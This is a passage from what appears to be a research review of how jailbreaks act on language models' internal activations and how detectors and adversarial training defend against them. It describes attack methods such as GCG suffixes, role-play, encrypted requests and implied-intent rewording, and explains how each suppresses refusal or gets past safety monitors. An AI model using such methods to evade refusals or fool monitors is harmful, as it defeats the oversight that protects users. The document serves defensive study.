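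Developers can also add a layer to block a newly discovered attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, after a jailbreak had led to US export controls, it had an additional classifier that blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases. Developers also have to deal with the false alarms that strict safeguards cause. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many legitimate requests.

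## Do different attacks move the activations the same way?

ReFAT and circuit breakers both depend on the assumption that attacks with very different text have much the same effect inside the model. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their results partly conflict.

### Switching refusal on and off

The case for a common mechanism starts with Arditi and colleagues, who tested the refusal direction on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting the direction at every layer and token position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma-7B replied that such information could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusal. Deleting it had little effect on most other abilities. Llama-3-70B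 scored 79.8 percent on MMLU without the direction and 79.9 percent with it.

How well the deletion worked depended on the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. Without the direction, Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to 63 percent of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but only 4 percent when it had its default one. For Qwen-72B, the figures were 79 and 78 percent. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording alone did not explain the gap. Llama-2 seems to have some way of refusing requests that does not need this direction.

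Arditi and colleagues also tested how a text attack affects the refusal direction. They ran each of 128 harmful requests through Qwen-1.8B three times: alone, with one adversarial suffix that jailbreaks the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. Since random suffixes are also improbable text, improbability alone evidently does not move the activations this way.

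They traced the change to attention heads, parallel units that each bring in information from some earlier tokens. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. This account is clear, but it covers only one suffix on one small model.

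### Four attacks and the reversed refusal direction

Yu and colleagues tested whether other attacks do the same. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks to 400 HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and kept the prompts that got a harmful answer. For each attack A and each layer, they computed the average shift

s = mean of h(A(x)) − mean of h(x),

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of the original request x, and h(A(x)) is the activation for the attacked version. They then measured the cosine similarity between s and −r, the refusal direction reversed.

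On all three models, the shifts from all four attacks lined up with −r in every layer except the earliest. As a random baseline, Yu and colleagues randomly split their harmful and harmless instructions into two groups and replaced r with the difference between the groups' average activations. The attacks' shifts lined up much less with that direction. GCG suffixes are improbable text, while PAIR's rewordings and most handwritten jailbreaks are fluent, so this is direct evidence that both kinds of text can push the activations away from refusal.

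Such a shift could still be a side effect of an attack that works in some other way. To check, Yu and colleagues ran the successful attacks again while resetting the refusal component at each layer:

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh + m,

where m is the average refusal component of the same requests before the attack. Take the two-number example from the introduction to the refusal direction, in which a suffix moved an activation from (5, 5) to (2, 3) and lowered its projection from 7 to 3.6. If the average for harmful requests is 6.4, the reset moves the activation to (3.68, 5.24), which projects to 6.4 again. Everything else the suffix did stays in place. The paraphrase in that example moved the activation to (9, 2) and left the projection at 7, so the reset would barely affect it.

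The reset disabled all four attacks without reducing the quality of the model's text. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, because an attack that did not affect the refusal direction would still have worked after the reset.

However, it does not give developers a ready-made defense, because Yu and colleagues applied the reset only to prompts they already knew to be harmful. Applying it to every prompt would probably make the model refuse harmless requests too, such as questions about yoga.

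### Comparing the attacks with one another

Two attacks can both move activations away from refusal but have nothing else in common. If each attack's shift has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with −r and the remaining components are perpendicular, the two shifts have a similarity of only 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Researchers therefore have to compare the shifts directly to find out how alike they are overall.

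Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type, they took 282 pairs of a plain request and its jailbroken version, and averaged the change in activations at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. They call this average a jailbreak vector. They compared only the types that worked reasonably well on a given model, which left 12 to 14 types for each of Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B.

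Every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive similarity, and the averages for the four models ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. The activations of language models tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. Comparing these averages with the similarity of two random directions, which is typically about 0.01 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, is therefore too easy a test.

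Ball and colleagues therefore added two control vectors. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely jailbreaks these models, and the other from 203 pairs of sad and happy statements. The jailbreak vectors were more similar to one another than to the Italian vector, and least similar to the happiness vector, although the gap was smaller on MPT-7B.

These controls rule out the cone as the whole explanation, but the jailbreak vectors could still be alike because most jailbreaks wrap a request in extra instructions, which translation does not do. The paper's collection contains a prompt that could have tested this. A jailbreak that forbids apologies and words such as "cannot" worked on 84 percent of requests to Vicuna-13B. An inverted version, which has the same format but invites the model to apologize, worked on 5 percent. If the inverted version's vector were also very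 similar to the others, much of the similarity would come from the format.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the vector from one type of jailbreak could stop other types. For each type, they took 20 jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. All the vectors had the same length. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded, averaged over types. "Distractors" jailbreaks hide the request among harmless writing tasks, and the last jailbreak vector comes from prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article with a given title.

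| Vector subtracted | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Evil confidant (role-play) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| Distractors | 1.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random direction | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

The GCG vector, computed entirely from gibberish suffixes, bears most directly on the dispute. Subtracting it stopped every sampled jailbreak on three models, including role-plays and other readable prompts. GCG rarely worked on MPT-7B, so that model has no GCG vector, but subtracting the vector from a fixed gibberish suffix cut the jailbreak success rate there to 1.8 percent. Adding jailbreak vectors made the models comply with harmful requests far more often than adding a random vector did.

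Subtracting a vector from every activation also damages the model. The steered Qwen model, which resisted almost every jailbreak, lost 16 percentage points on MMLU. The Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8 points, so general damage is less likely to explain why fewer jailbreaks worked on them. Subtracting a random vector of the same length also disturbs the model, but more than half of the jailbreaks still worked.

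### One shift, several causes

Ball and colleagues then asked what the jailbreak vectors have in common. An obvious possibility is that they all weaken the model's signal that a request is harmful. To test this, they computed a harmfulness vector much as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction, except that they used ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful prompt into a harmless one. On every model except MPT-7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed moderately away from the harmfulness vector.

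Removing the harmfulness component from all the jailbreak vectors left them nearly as similar as before. This isn't very surprising, because the component may contribute little to their similarity. Suppose two jailbreak vectors have a similarity of 0.6 with each other, and each has a similarity of −0.4 with the harmfulness vector. The shared harmfulness component contributes (−0.4)², or 0.16, to the 0.6. Without it, the similarity is (0.6 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.52.

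Steering with the trimmed vectors gave a very different result. The numbers are again the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded, averaged over the jailbreak vectors.

| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness component removed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT-7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

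On the first three models, one component of the vectors explains little of their similarity but much of their power to stop jailbreaks. Most of what the vectors have in common therefore matters less for whether a jailbreak works, so a high cosine similarity between two attacks is poor evidence that they share a mechanism. The steering test is much better evidence, and it supports a shared mechanism that involves harmfulness on three of the four models. On MPT-7B, the jailbreaks seem to share something different.

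Within a model, a larger drop in the harmfulness signal did not go with a higher success rate either. Distractors and a jailbreak that asks for poems lowered the signal most, but the poem jailbreak worked on only 33 percent of requests to Vicuna-13B. The evil confidant role-play lowered it much less on Qwen and worked 96 percent of the time.

One possible reason is that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, so it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a representation of harmfulness, whereas their own suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. They acknowledge that this direction might represent harm or danger as much as refusal. Token position may also explain some of the disagreement, because activations at the end of the prompt already reflect whether the model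 is about to refuse. When Ball and colleagues computed the harmfulness vector from all tokens of the request, jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal less on every model except MPT-7B.

A defender can use a probe trained on harmfulness to catch attacks that suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal intact, though the probe will miss attacks that hide that signal.

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) looked for these differences in individual attention heads. It measured how much each head contributes to starting a reply with a refusing word such as "Sorry" or an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one head stood out for refusal and another for agreement. The next table shows how active the two heads were under seven attacks. A value of 1 is the refusal head's activity on plain harmful requests, or the agreement head's activity on harmless requests.

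| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |

In He and colleagues' measurements of this model, the attacks' effects differed in more than degree, although the paper concludes that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement to different degrees. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head fully active and also activated the agreement head. GPTFuzz, which mutates jailbreak templates, did almost the reverse. DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional scenes, made both heads behave almost as they do for a harmless request.

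GCG produces gibberish and PAIR produces ordinary sentences, yet their rows are identical, so the division does not depend on how the text looks. It also does not hold across models, since PAIR activated the agreement head only weakly on Vicuna-13B, at 0.34. These are also only two of about a thousand heads in a model, and other heads may account for much of the effect.

These results are consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that attacks move the activations away from refusal. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, so an attack can lower the projection by weakening what is typical of harmful requests or by adding what is typical of harmless ones. Suppose the projection equals a refusal signal minus an agreement signal. A plain harmful request has a refusal signal of 5 and an agreement signal of 0, so its projection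 is 5. One attack cuts the refusal signal to 0, and another raises the agreement signal to 5. Both attacks reduce the projection to 0 and shift the activations directly along −r. A monitor on the refusal signal would catch the second attack but miss the first.

The reset that Yu and colleagues applied would stop both attacks, because it restores the projection onto the refusal direction to 5 regardless of why it fell. Their experiment shows that attacks have to lower this projection to succeed, but not that they lower it in the same way.

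### More than one way to switch off refusal

A defense built on a single direction also works only if no other direction matters. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, while deleting it would make the model answer harmful ones and leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged.

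They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone here consists of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular vectors of length one, and every combination works as a refusal direction. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions.

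Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one direction, a perpendicular one often grew weaker in later layers, because those layers mix the two. They therefore looked for directions where deleting one did not change the strength of another at any layer, and found several. Deleting any one of these jailbroke the models far more often than deleting a random direction, although each new direction was less effective than the ones before it. On Gemma-2-2B, deleting four or more together was a more effective jailbreak than deleting the usual refusal direction.

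An attacker who can only type text cannot delete directions, so these extra mechanisms would matter little unless text could reach them. Wollschläger and colleagues ran a GCG search with an added goal of suppressing one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, about as often as deleting that direction did. The search also kept GCG's usual goal, so the suffixes may have suppressed the ordinary refusal direction too. Still, a model trained to refuse without one direction could remain vulnerable to text that works through another. The tests of DeepRefusal also suggest this, since GCG still succeeded on half the requests after training with only the deletion.

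*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) tests more directly how much protection the refusal direction gives. Its defense reads a model's activations and blocks prompts that look harmful. It uses the projection onto the refusal direction at each layer, along with signals from small classifiers called support vector machines. These classifiers can draw curved boundaries between harmful and harmless activations, so they can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. A random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, combines all the signals into one score.

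They also built versions that use only some of these signals. The table gives attack success rates in percent for two sets of prompts, one asking for malware and the other telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

| Signals used | Malware, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Malware, Llama-3.1-8B | Malware, Gemma-3-12B | Ignore instructions, Qwen | Ignore instructions, Llama | Ignore instructions, Gemma |
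|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91 | 9 | 24 | 50 | 43 | 50 |
| One refusal direction | 89 | 5 | 21 | 52 | 44 | 54 |
| Several refusal directions | 29 | 4 | 25 | 53 | 32 | 53 |
| Curved boundaries only | 33 | 2 | 26 | 46 | 20 | 37 |
| One direction and straight boundaries | 61 | 7 | 8 | 43 | 18 | 29 |
| One direction and curved boundaries | 4 | 5 | 10 | 41 | 18 | 40 |

The single refusal direction blocked very few attacks. On the second set it blocked none, perhaps because a prompt that tells a model to ignore its instructions doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. Adding other signals usually helped, and on Qwen the combination cut the malware success rate from 89 to 4 percent.

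Goren and colleagues take this as support for nonlinear signals. However, curved boundaries did far better than straight ones only on Qwen. Straight boundaries did better on Gemma in both tests, and the two were about equal on Llama. The table supports reading more than one direction, but whether the extra signals need to be nonlinear seems to depend on the model.

### The attacks left out of the averages

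Yu and colleagues averaged only over prompts that succeeded, and Ball and colleagues compared only the types of jailbreak that worked. This choice may explain some of the agreement they found. Both measured activations at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to refuse or comply. Any two successful attacks therefore share at least the shift from refusing a plain harmful request to complying. That probably inflates the similarity, but it can't explain all of it, because the attacks already move the activations in similar ways in the middle layers. Taking the same measurements on failed attacks would help separate the shift toward compliance from the attacks' other effects. If failed attacks moved the activations just as far, that movement could not be what makes an attack succeed.

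Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose refusal points along (1, 0), and an attack shifts half of the requests by (−1, 5) and the other half by (−1, −5). The average shift is (−1, 0), which is exactly opposite to refusal. But each request's shift has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with that average.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by predicting the outcome of individual prompts, including failures. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests, which gave 10,800 prompts including the originals. They ran these on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained linear and small neural-network probes to predict from the last token's activation whether each prompt would succeed.

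When the test prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three models and at least 70 percent on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. On the omitted attack, average accuracy was typically below 70 percent, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred consistently well only on the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the activations.

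The same result could also arise if the probes learned to recognize which attack a prompt uses and how often that attack succeeds. The median success rate was 2 to 26 percent depending on the model, while the best attack on Mistral exceeded 90 percent, so a probe can score well this way. That would not help it with an attack that was missing from training, even if all the attacks work through the same mechanism. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist which their probes did not find.

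Another of their experiments suggests that the attacks have something in common. They used the probes, trained on all the attacks together, to alter the model's activations on plain harmful requests. Pushing the activations toward what a probe classifies as a successful attack nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers in the strongest case, and pushing them the other way reduced it. So the features the probes learned from disguised requests also affected undisguised ones. The small neural networks guided these changes better than the linear probes did.

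Ball and colleagues measured how a jailbreak changes a request on average, while Kirch and colleagues asked what distinguishes the prompts that succeed from those that fail. Their findings also conflict less than they seem to. Both could be true if all jailbreaks push the activations away from refusal, but something specific to each one determines whether the push is enough.

Clusters of jailbreak prompts in activation space are weaker evidence still. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts form separate groups inside eight models, including base models, which are not trained to follow instructions or refuse, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety behavior removed. In a model that does not refuse, the separation can hardly come from suppressed refusal and more likely reflects the topic and style of the prompts.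 Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two groups separate clearly does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. This may not matter for detecting attacks, since a detector can use any reliable difference.

### Encoded requests

The studies that found a common shift tested little text stranger than a GCG suffix. Ball and colleagues left out jailbreaks encoded in base64 or rot13. Base64 turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and rot13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Prompts encoded in these ways are improbable as text and contain no readable words for a model to recognize as harmful. Ball and colleagues did include requests without vowels and requests with digits in place of letters, but excluded them from the comparison because they succeeded at most 19 percent of the time on the four main models. Kirch and colleagues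 had base64 and rot13 prompts in their data, but held out only the ten most successful attacks.

The closest evidence comes from CodeChameleon, an attack that encrypts requests. He et al. trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, and on Llama-2-7B the probes classified CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer. The effect of GCG looked more mixed. When they translated one GCG prompt's late-layer activations into words, "Sure" and "Sorry" both ranked among the top five. On Llama-3-8B, CodeChameleon reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.43, while GCG left it at 0.85.

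This suggests that an encrypted request may never produce a strong refusal signal. Its activations would still differ greatly from those of the plain request, in a direction away from refusal, so it could look like any other jailbreak in a chart of average shifts. But training a model to refuse when the refusal direction is missing helps only if the model has some other sign that the request is harmful. That may be why ReFAT, which did well against GCG and PAIR, hardly reduced the harmfulness of Llama-3-8B's answers to CodeChameleon.

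## Is unusual text a reliable sign of an attack?

Filtering out unusual text before it reaches the model and leaving readable requests to safety training works only if unusual text is a good sign of an attack. But many harmful requests look ordinary, and many harmless ones look strange. This also affects detectors that read activations.

### Harmful requests in ordinary language

A perplexity filter lets fluent requests through by design, so something else has to catch the harmful ones. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested how well other monitors catch them, using 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Each request had three versions with the same intent, one that stated the harmful aim bluntly, one that stated it plainly, and one that only implied it. Karne sent every version to the open model Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a version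 as answered if any reply complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of those that only implied the aim.

An implied request could be milder than the blunt original, in which case the model would be right to answer it. To check, Karne had two automatic graders judge the replies against the original requests. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these, both graders found at least one harmful reply.

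Karne then tried seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text guards such as WildGuard, and three read Gemma's activations. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Of the implied requests that Gemma answered, the text guards caught 4 to 55 percent and the activation monitors caught 21 to 24 percent. Every monitor did better on the requests that Gemma would have refused anyway.

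The activation monitors do poorly because softer wording weakens the model's harmfulness signal, so the model answers and a probe that relies on the same signal misses the request. Something similar happens inside a text guard. Karne took the average difference between the activations for blunt and implied wording in one guard, Qwen3Guard, and added it to the activations for implied requests. The share of requests flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent, although the text had not changed. A shift computed entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96 percent, so this guard was responding largely to bluntness.

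Combining monitors helped little. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests and flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts. The best single guard let through 153 at its original threshold, but 116 when its threshold was loosened to flag the same share of harmless prompts. Anthropic saw a larger benefit from combining a probe with a text classifier, which together did much better than either alone. However, Anthropic's testers wrote elaborate jailbreaks, while Karne's requests are disguised only by indirect wording.

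### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues use probabilities to distinguish data-specific prompts from model-specific ones. Let q̃(x) be the probability of a prompt x among prompts that precede harmful answers in natural language, and let p̃(x) be the corresponding probability under a particular model. A data-specific prompt has a high q̃(x), and p̃(x) should be high for most models too. For a model-specific prompt, p̃(x) is higher than q̃(x) on the model under attack and much lower on other models.

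Nobody can compute q̃(x) directly, so Hu and colleagues measured how often attacks transfer to other models. They attacked Llama-3-8B in three ways and sent the prompts to five other models, including two versions of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers or latent adversarial training (LAT). Prompts written by a diffusion language model transferred far more often than GCG suffixes. They also transferred more often than prompts from best-of-N, which randomly scrambles words, changes capitals and alters characters until a version works.

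GCG and best-of-N are model-specific attacks, which exploit quirks of one model, and both produce unusual text. Unusual text is therefore a fairly reliable sign of a model-specific attack, although a fluent prompt could also exploit such a quirk. It is an unreliable sign of data-specific attacks, which use natural-language prompts that safety training missed.

### Where the remaining risk comes from

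Adversarial training tries to minimize what Hu and colleagues call the population robust risk:

R = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ],

where x is a prompt, y a harmful answer to it, δ a change to the prompt's embeddings, and L a loss that is high when the model gives the harmful answer. The average runs over all the prompts and harmful answers that occur in natural language.

Training can fall short in two ways. Developers train on a limited set of prompts, so their average may leave out whole kinds of request. They also search for the worst δ with a limited number of gradient steps, so they may not find it. Hu and colleagues argue that continuous adversarial training (CAT) and similar methods have mostly reduced the second error. Searching more thoroughly around "How do I make a Molotov cocktail?" does little for a model that was never trained on such questions in the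 past tense.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates the missing prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at answering a prompt but not at writing a prompt to fit a given answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so they give one, LLaDA-8B, the opening of a harmful answer and have it fill in the prompt.

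For each harmful request in HarmBench's training set, they generate 1,000 prompts, try them on the target model, and keep the 16 that get the most harmful answers. They then run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. Here, CAT's search for harmful embedding changes has no practical limit on distance, but it is limited to 20 steps for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. An added loss term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those of the original.

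Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the first error. Suppose the loss lies between −M and M, and the average total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts and natural ones is at most ε. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The risk computed with the diffusion model then differs from the true risk by at most 2Mε. If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the difference is at most 1. If ε is 1, the bound is 10, which is the full width of the loss range, so it guarantees nothing. Hu and colleagues assume a value for ε without measuring it. Keeping only the most effective prompts also moves the training data away from the distribution in the theorem.

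The test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The direct attack repeats the unchanged request up to 1,000 times, and Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. The numbers are percentages.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
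| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
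| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

DAT's large lead comes entirely from Inpainting, which uses the same diffusion method that produced DAT's training prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the other four attacks together broke at most 10 percent of requests to the MixAT model (the sum of their success rates) and at least 8 percent of requests to the DAT model. Past-tense rewordings or translations, which Hu and colleagues use to motivate their method, would have been a more independent test, but the comparison includes neither. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the main results give an Inpainting success rate of 32 percent for Llama-3-8B, while a separate experiment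 with 16 prompts per request reports 22 percent.

The model trained on diffusion prompts without embedding changes resisted Inpainting, but best-of-N succeeded against it on 88 percent of requests. CAT had nearly the opposite result. Each half of the method mainly reduces the error it targets. Best-of-N produces some of the strangest text in the comparison. Even without a filter, CAT and LAT stopped it completely on Llama-3-8B, and CAT cut its success rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 98 to 11 percent. Developers can therefore handle at least some unusual text by training on internal changes.

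The choice of training prompts also matters. Inpainting succeeded 54 percent of the time after Hu and colleagues trained on one diffusion prompt per request, and 22 percent of the time after they trained on 16. When they used the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000, it succeeded 61 percent of the time, so training on one effective prompt protected against Inpainting better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

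MixAT trains largely on persuasive rewordings in ordinary language, and only a tenth of its examples contain GCG suffixes. Its failure against Inpainting therefore seems more likely to come from the narrow range of those rewordings than from training on model-specific attacks such as GCG, the cause Hu and colleagues suggest.

DAT makes both models refuse more harmless requests. Its XSTest compliance is the same as CAT's on Llama-3-8B and 8 points lower than CAT's on Qwen. Circuit breakers don't appear to increase refusals of harmless requests, but their training data included XSTest prompts. These compliance figures can be compared only with one another, because the undefended Llama-3-8B scores 66 percent here and 98 percent in the MixAT tests.

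### Harmless requests that look strange

Alon and Kamfonas found that perplexity filters raise false alarms on code, misspellings and foreign words. Newer detectors look for unusual meaning instead of improbable tokens. They learn what harmless requests look like and flag whatever differs, so developers don't need to collect examples of attacks. This approach might also catch attacks nobody has seen before.

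Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for this approach in *Trust The Typical*, arguing that adversarial prompts must depart from typical language to work. Their detector, T3, embeds each prompt with three separate text encoders and measures how close it lies to a collection of safe prompts. A statistical model of these measurements, fitted only to safe data, then gives the prompt an anomaly score.

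With a threshold that catches 95 percent of harmful text, T3 wrongly flagged only 2 percent of safe prompts in a test on offensive language. On HarmBench, where many harmful requests read like ordinary instructions, the better of its two versions wrongly flagged 59 percent of safe prompts. The rate was 4.4 percent for an attack that disguises harmful requests as study questions. Such detectors can therefore catch some readable disguises, although this attack may have been easy to detect because its requests share one format.

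T3 was trained on English text, and Ganguly and colleagues report that it works in more than 14 languages and on code. Their test doesn't establish this, because the harmful prompts came from a benchmark in each language or domain, while the safe prompts came from the same general collections as the training data. A detector that flagged everything in German would do well on harmful German prompts and safe English ones. The test also needed harmless German prompts. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, warns that false alarms may fall unfairly on users whose language or context differs from the training data, but does not measure how often this happens.

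*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a detector for models that accept images, shows how large the problem can be. It starts with 40 short concepts for each category of harm, which GPT-4o generated from written safety policies. It then uses embeddings from an encoder called CLIP to measure how strongly an input's text and image match each concept. A small autoencoder network learns to compress and reconstruct these match scores for harmless inputs. If it reconstructs a new input's scores badly, the detector treats the input as an attack. The detector also updates its concepts during use, replacing the least-used one with whatever the existing concepts don't explain in a new input.

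Nian and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.955 for their detector, compared with 0.851 for the best earlier one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing would give 0.5. But all their harmless inputs came from one collection, MM-Vet.

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of harmless input that the detector had not seen, plain text instructions and questions about medical images. The detector still caught 94.5 percent of attacks, compared with 97.6 percent before, but the share of flagged inputs that were really attacks fell from 95 to 57 percent. Adding harmless inputs lowers that share even for a detector that works as well as before, so the fall in AUROC from 0.91 to 0.71 is better evidence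 that the detector did worse. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so on average the medical questions looked slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

### Comparing a request with known attacks

Hua and colleagues' repair is to ask whether an input is closer to known attacks than to harmless examples. They take the activation at the last token in a middle layer of the guarded model, and a small network reduces it to 256 numbers. The score is

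s(x) = D(x, nearest harmless group) − D(x, nearest attack group),

where D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how spread out a group is in each direction. Suppose a medical question lies 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 14 from the nearest attack group. A detector that flags anything more than 5 units from harmless data would reject it. The contrastive score is −5, so the question passes.

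The score estimates how much more likely an input is among attacks than among harmless inputs. Perplexity makes a similar comparison, but it is the ideal test only if attacks are random strings. A developer with examples of real attacks doesn't need to assume this.

For their main test, Hua and colleagues used harmless inputs from datasets not used in training and attacks of mostly unfamiliar types. The next table gives percentages for two vision-language models. The nearest-neighbor version of the repair uses the distance to the 50th-nearest example instead of the distance to a group.

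| Detector | Reads | Attacks caught, LLaVA | Harmless flagged, LLaVA | Attacks caught, Qwen2.5-VL | Harmless flagged, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP embeddings | 70.6 | 27.1 | same | same |
| JailDAM with contrast | CLIP embeddings | 93.4 | 24.4 | same | same |
| HiddenDetect | Activations | 79.9 | 16.8 | 85.4 | 37.3 |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 96.9 | 64.9 | 85.1 | 44.7 |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbors | Activations | 94.1 | 10.1 | 96.1 | 17.8 |
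| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | Activations | 97.2 | 15.2 | 98.2 | 24.2 |

Access to the model's internals does not prevent false alarms. HiddenDetect, which checks the activations for signs of refusal, wrongly flagged 17 percent of harmless inputs on one model and 37 percent on the other. Hua and colleagues' own detectors do better but still flag at least one harmless input in ten. They note that an operator could set a stricter threshold, but they do not report how many attacks the detectors would then catch. Adding the contrast to JailDAM mainly helped it catch more attacks, and lowered its false alarm rate by less than 3 percentage points.

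The contrastive detectors lose part of the appeal of anomaly detection because they need examples of attacks. They failed to recognize jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation when they had no examples of them, but five to ten examples were enough to fix this.

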